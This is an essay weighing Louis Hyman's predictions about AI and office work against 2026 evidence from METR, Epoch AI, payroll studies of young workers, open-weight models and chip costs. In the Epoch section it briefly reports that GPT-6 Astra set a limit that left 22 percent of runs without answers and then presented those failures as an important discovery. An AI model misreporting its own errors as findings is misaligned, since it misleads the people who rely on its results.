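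Longer projects are harder for AI models. In June METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that it probably could not reliably carry out research projects lasting several weeks by itself. By autumn the next version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though METR (2026) still thought it unlikely to automate AI research fully. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

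The research group Epoch AI has tested models on something closer to ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models attempt the group's own tasks, such as designing charts and planning research, and staff marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and the work on every task would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was studying. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

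Hyman is right, for now, that the software needs people, and Epoch's staff are spending their time on the judgment he expects to become more valuable. But that leaves open how many people it needs. Threshing machines needed people to feed them, but fewer than threshing by hand did, so English laborers lost their winter work. Epoch dropped making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and the group has now partly automated that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to other tasks as models reach the required standard, and until then someone has to find and fix the mistakes.

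## Who gains and who loses

Employers largely decide how many office workers to keep once software does part of the work. In 2023 Hyman expected the best companies to keep their people and give them harder problems.

### What companies do with the saved time

Each member of a team of eight might spend five hours of an eight-hour day on reports. If one of them gets ChatGPT to write a macro that does the reports in seconds, the team saves about 40 hours of work a day. That leaves 24 hours of other work, which three people can do.

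Suppose each employee costs the company $80,000 a year. The company can dismiss five of the eight and save $400,000 a year, starting almost at once. Or it can keep all eight and use the 40 spare hours a day for other work. Over 250 working days that is 10,000 hours, so the new work has to bring in more than $40 an hour to be worth more than the dismissals. Chasing unpaid invoices might well bring in that much, but writing longer reports probably wouldn't.

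Hyman thinks companies that promote the people who automate will be more profitable in the long run. There is a good reason to believe this, though he only touches on it when he admits that automating your own tasks can be scary. An employee who automates a report with a macro may be the only person who knows that it now takes seconds. If the company dismisses people for such discoveries, the next employee to make one will keep quiet about it. A promotion gives her a reason to share it. But the company can promote her and still dismiss five of her colleagues, so Hyman's policy does not rule out the cuts he calls shortsighted.

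The company can also shrink the team without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. If one person leaves every six months, the team goes from eight to three in two and a half years.

Many companies seem to be doing something like this. In *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), human resources executives say AI has mostly led companies to merge roles and leave jobs unfilled. Gizmodo reports that the heads of Shopify and Duolingo have told their companies to try AI before hiring a person, and that PwC dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, with its chairman citing AI. Layoffs are harder to interpret. DG Trésor, part of France's finance ministry, finds the first redundancies attributable to AI mainly in finance and IT. But SIEPR suspects that some companies that blame AI for layoffs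 really want to free up cash for AI investments or undo pandemic hiring.

Total headcount has barely moved. Only 5 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. SIEPR also cites a study in which firms that adopted AI had 10 percent more employees two years later. The firms that spent the most accounted for the growth. This is encouraging for Hyman, although companies that are already growing may also buy more AI. A growing company can also need fewer workers of some kinds. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates the effect of higher productivity across the whole firm from the effect of changes in the tasks of particular kinds of worker.

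About two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, and 31 percent of the users told Genre and Parpais (2026) that they had already seen productivity gains. The firms expect larger gains over the next three years, a moderately negative effect on employment, and no significant fall in their prices. The price expectations are a problem for Hyman's argument, because without price cuts like Ford's, customers have no new reason to buy more.

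Genre and Parpais also conclude that the main challenge now is organization rather than adoption, much as Hyman wrote in 2023. He may well be right that reorganizing an office takes a generation, but employers can leave vacancies unfilled without reorganizing anything, so workers could feel the losses years before the better jobs arrive.

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer think the outcome depends on who has power. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they argue that most people's wages have grown slowly because policy decisions strengthened employers, as unions declined and the federal minimum wage eroded, and that technology had little to do with it. If they are right, the eight people in the example will need bargaining power to get more rewarding, better-paid work. Office cleaning has mostly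 resisted automation and still pays badly, because many people can do it and few can bargain for more. That is evidence against Hyman's claim that work that cannot be automated will be better paid "almost by definition".

### Programmers and radiologists

In *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, Hyman expects only coders to lose their jobs. He also predicts more demand for software architects, who design programs and decide how to organize data.

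Coders as a group have not lost their jobs so far. According to SIEPR, employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly than before, and over the past year job postings for software developers rose faster than those for other occupations. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, describes a two-year downturn in employment in the programming industry in both France and the United States, while the industry's output rose. Both can be true because SIEPR's figures cover occupations and Insee's cover an industry, which includes the receptionist at a software company but not the programmer at a bank.

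The losses have fallen mostly on the young. Insee thinks this is true in both countries, and American payroll data show that employment has fallen for young software developers but held steady or risen for older ones. This may reflect Hyman's distinction between coders and architects, if junior staff mainly write code and senior staff decide what to build. But age is only a rough guide to the work someone does, and most architects started out as coders.

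For everyone else, radiologists are the most encouraging example. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review reports that they are now in short supply, even though hospitals can choose from more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by American regulators. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories and decide how urgent each case is. The population is also aging, and some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month. A radiologist who reads scans faster can therefore immediately read more of them, whereas few offices have that many customers waiting.

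### The warning about college graduates

In his 2026 interview with Johns Hopkins, Hyman said that automation may displace college graduates for the first time. Few of the threshers and assembly workers in his historical examples had a degree. He bases most of his optimism on those examples, but they are a weaker guide to what happens next if a degree no longer offers much protection.

The warning is also hard to reconcile with his essays. In 2023 he expected white-collar jobs, many of which graduates hold, to become more stimulating. In *Hooray!*, published the same spring as the interview, he writes that for everyone but coders "the bundle of workplace tasks will become much better". He concedes that people have been "automated out of work before", but adds that this is nothing new.

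AI may affect people who already have a job differently from people looking for their first one. A 45-year-old accountant may hand her dull tasks to AI and enjoy the rest of her work more, while her firm takes on fewer trainees because trainees used to do those tasks. Hyman does not draw this distinction in either essay, but it would let him keep both his optimism and his warning, and it fits much of the evidence.

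The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks were to language models, then tracked employment in each group by age.

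Overall employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three, a relative decline of about 19 percent in the exposed occupations. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in those exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

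The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those who already had such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and base pay changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, which show whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. Among workers over 40, employment grew somewhat more in occupations where users mostly work with the model. In Hyman's terms, AI may substitute for trainees while complementing their managers.

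Experience also seems to matter. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and it grew faster among experienced workers in occupations that depend on practice. The clerk at the medical supply company probably knows where missing medicine tends to turn up because she has spent years tracking orders. If software takes over the tracking, her successor will have to learn this another way.

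As Brynjolfsson and colleagues say, none of this proves that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who may be having a few bad years for other reasons. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who went to college shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller gap could more easily be due to chance. But if AI is the reason graduates are struggling, this adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. SIEPR points out that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and finds a direct effect of AI more plausible from 2024.

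The French evidence looks similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (2026), studied permanent contracts up to March 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that hiring of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, which means about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But young people also kept their jobs more often, with contract endings falling by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least, so this does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

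Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI caused the country's fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak for young people in general.

Graduate unemployment is the most direct test of Hyman's warning. It reached 5.6 percent in the United States in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the following June to August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is normally highest. They found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young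 people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the result.

Fairlie and Wu's findings conflict less with the payroll study than they appear to. A graduate who cannot get into an exposed occupation may take a job in a less exposed one, where young people's employment has grown. She will not count as unemployed, though she may earn less than she expected. Similarly, some young women who would have become telephone operators went into restaurant work instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, so Hyman may be wrong to single out graduates.

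### Whether a few companies will control AI

In *Hooray!*, Hyman rejects as unreasonable the common fear that OpenAI and a handful of rivals will control AI and charge whatever they like. He says monopolies in the last century never lasted more than a few years before regulation or competition ended them. This argument is weaker than his arguments about AI itself, because AT&T dominated American telephone service for most of the century, and regulators protected it for much of that time.

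Hyman begins with open-weight models, hundreds of which anyone can download free from Hugging Face. He thinks users who don't mind being a few months behind never need to pay for a model. The lag is still roughly that long in December 2026. The strongest public models belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind them. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released.

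A clerk who wants to match two spreadsheets won't notice the difference. But many customers evidently find something worth paying for. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) counted a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Hyman also allows that a monopoly could follow if one company built a "god-like" artificial general intelligence.

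He also argues that people can run many models at home. In *On The Virtue of Small AI* he says a Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory can run useful models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and one with 32 gigabytes can run considerably smarter ones. Quantizing a model, which means storing each parameter less precisely, makes it smaller. Eight billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Hyman says a quantized model keeps much of its ability.

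All of this concerns inference, or running a finished model. Hyman notes in a footnote that training a new frontier model takes a data center. The users he describes therefore depend on companies that choose to train models and give them away. DeepSeek, the Chinese company which made what he considered the best open model, cannot take back what people have downloaded, but it could decide not to release its next model.

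### Falling chip prices

DeepSeek's large model needs chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars, but Hyman expects such costs to collapse. He takes a $10,000 chip as an example and first applies Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at a constant price. After ten years, or five doublings, the same computing power would cost $10,000 divided by 2⁵, or $312.50. He says the graphics chips that run AI double their operations per dollar faster, in about 18 months. At that rate, ten years would bring 6.67 doublings and lower the price to about $98.

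The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out memory, which Hyman treats as the main constraint in his advice about Macs. Prices also depend on competition. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Nvidia kept more than half of its revenue as profit, so it was charging far more than its chips cost to make. In ten years, a $98 chip would run the models of 2026, but the big companies would presumably have newer ones.

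Even so, Hyman probably underestimates how fast AI is getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Hyman's faster rate for chips is equivalent to only 1.6-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Better chips can explain only a small part of that drop, which supports Hyman's point that models are also becoming more efficient.

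Cheap AI won't necessarily make ownership more equal. Electricity became cheap enough for almost every household, but large utilities went on supplying it. Hyman's answer is that people will use AI to make their own products. He writes that the industrial age needed billion-dollar factories, but now anyone with a laptop can make software for a small niche and sell it around the world. Many more people will certainly be able to make software, but they may not be able to earn a living from it, since their customers will be able to make it too.

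Falling prices would also hurt anyone who has just filled a data center with chips. In an unsigned reply under *Hooray!*, a commenter, apparently Hyman, points out that the rails of a railroad that went bankrupt in 1880 were still worth something, as was the unused fiber-optic cable left over from the early internet. The chips in a bankrupt data center would not hold their value like that. At Hyman's faster rate, a chip bought for $10,000 would compete after three years with new ones that do the same work for $2,500. The commenter concludes that this boom is not producing the kind of cheap, durable assets on which investors built many industrial fortunes.

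AI could become more concentrated because a company that wants to keep training the best models has to replace its chips every few years, and only very rich companies can keep doing that. If weaker rivals go bankrupt, newcomers will not be able to buy a lasting network at a bargain price, the way they could buy a bankrupt railroad's.

### Wages as a political choice

Hyman does not expect cheap AI to cure the inequities of capitalism. Yet the only new regulation he proposes in *Hooray!* concerns electricity. He would bar data centers from the existing grid and require them to use carbon-free power, which he thinks would push AI companies to make nuclear, solar, wind and geothermal energy cheaper. Until then, the rule would probably make data centers more expensive, and the richest companies could most easily afford them.

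Hyman regards rising wages as a political choice, and cites workers' efforts to organize and the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's program of reforms in the 1930s. This is close to what Bivens and Zipperer argue, and it fits *Temp*. It fits *Hooray!* less well, because there he says that better tools generally raise pay and blames growing inequality on offices that misused their computers. If wages depend on politics, inequality could keep growing even if offices used their computers properly.

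The New Deal also helped different workers in different ways. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected the right to form a union and bargain collectively. A union might win the eight people in the reporting team a share of the savings and stop the company from dismissing five of them. It could do much less for the graduate the company would have hired when a team member left. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required extra pay for long hours, which gave employers a reason to hire another person instead of keeping existing staff late. At companies where employees who use AI work into the evening, a similar rule might create some openings for graduates, although American overtime law exempts many salaried professionals.
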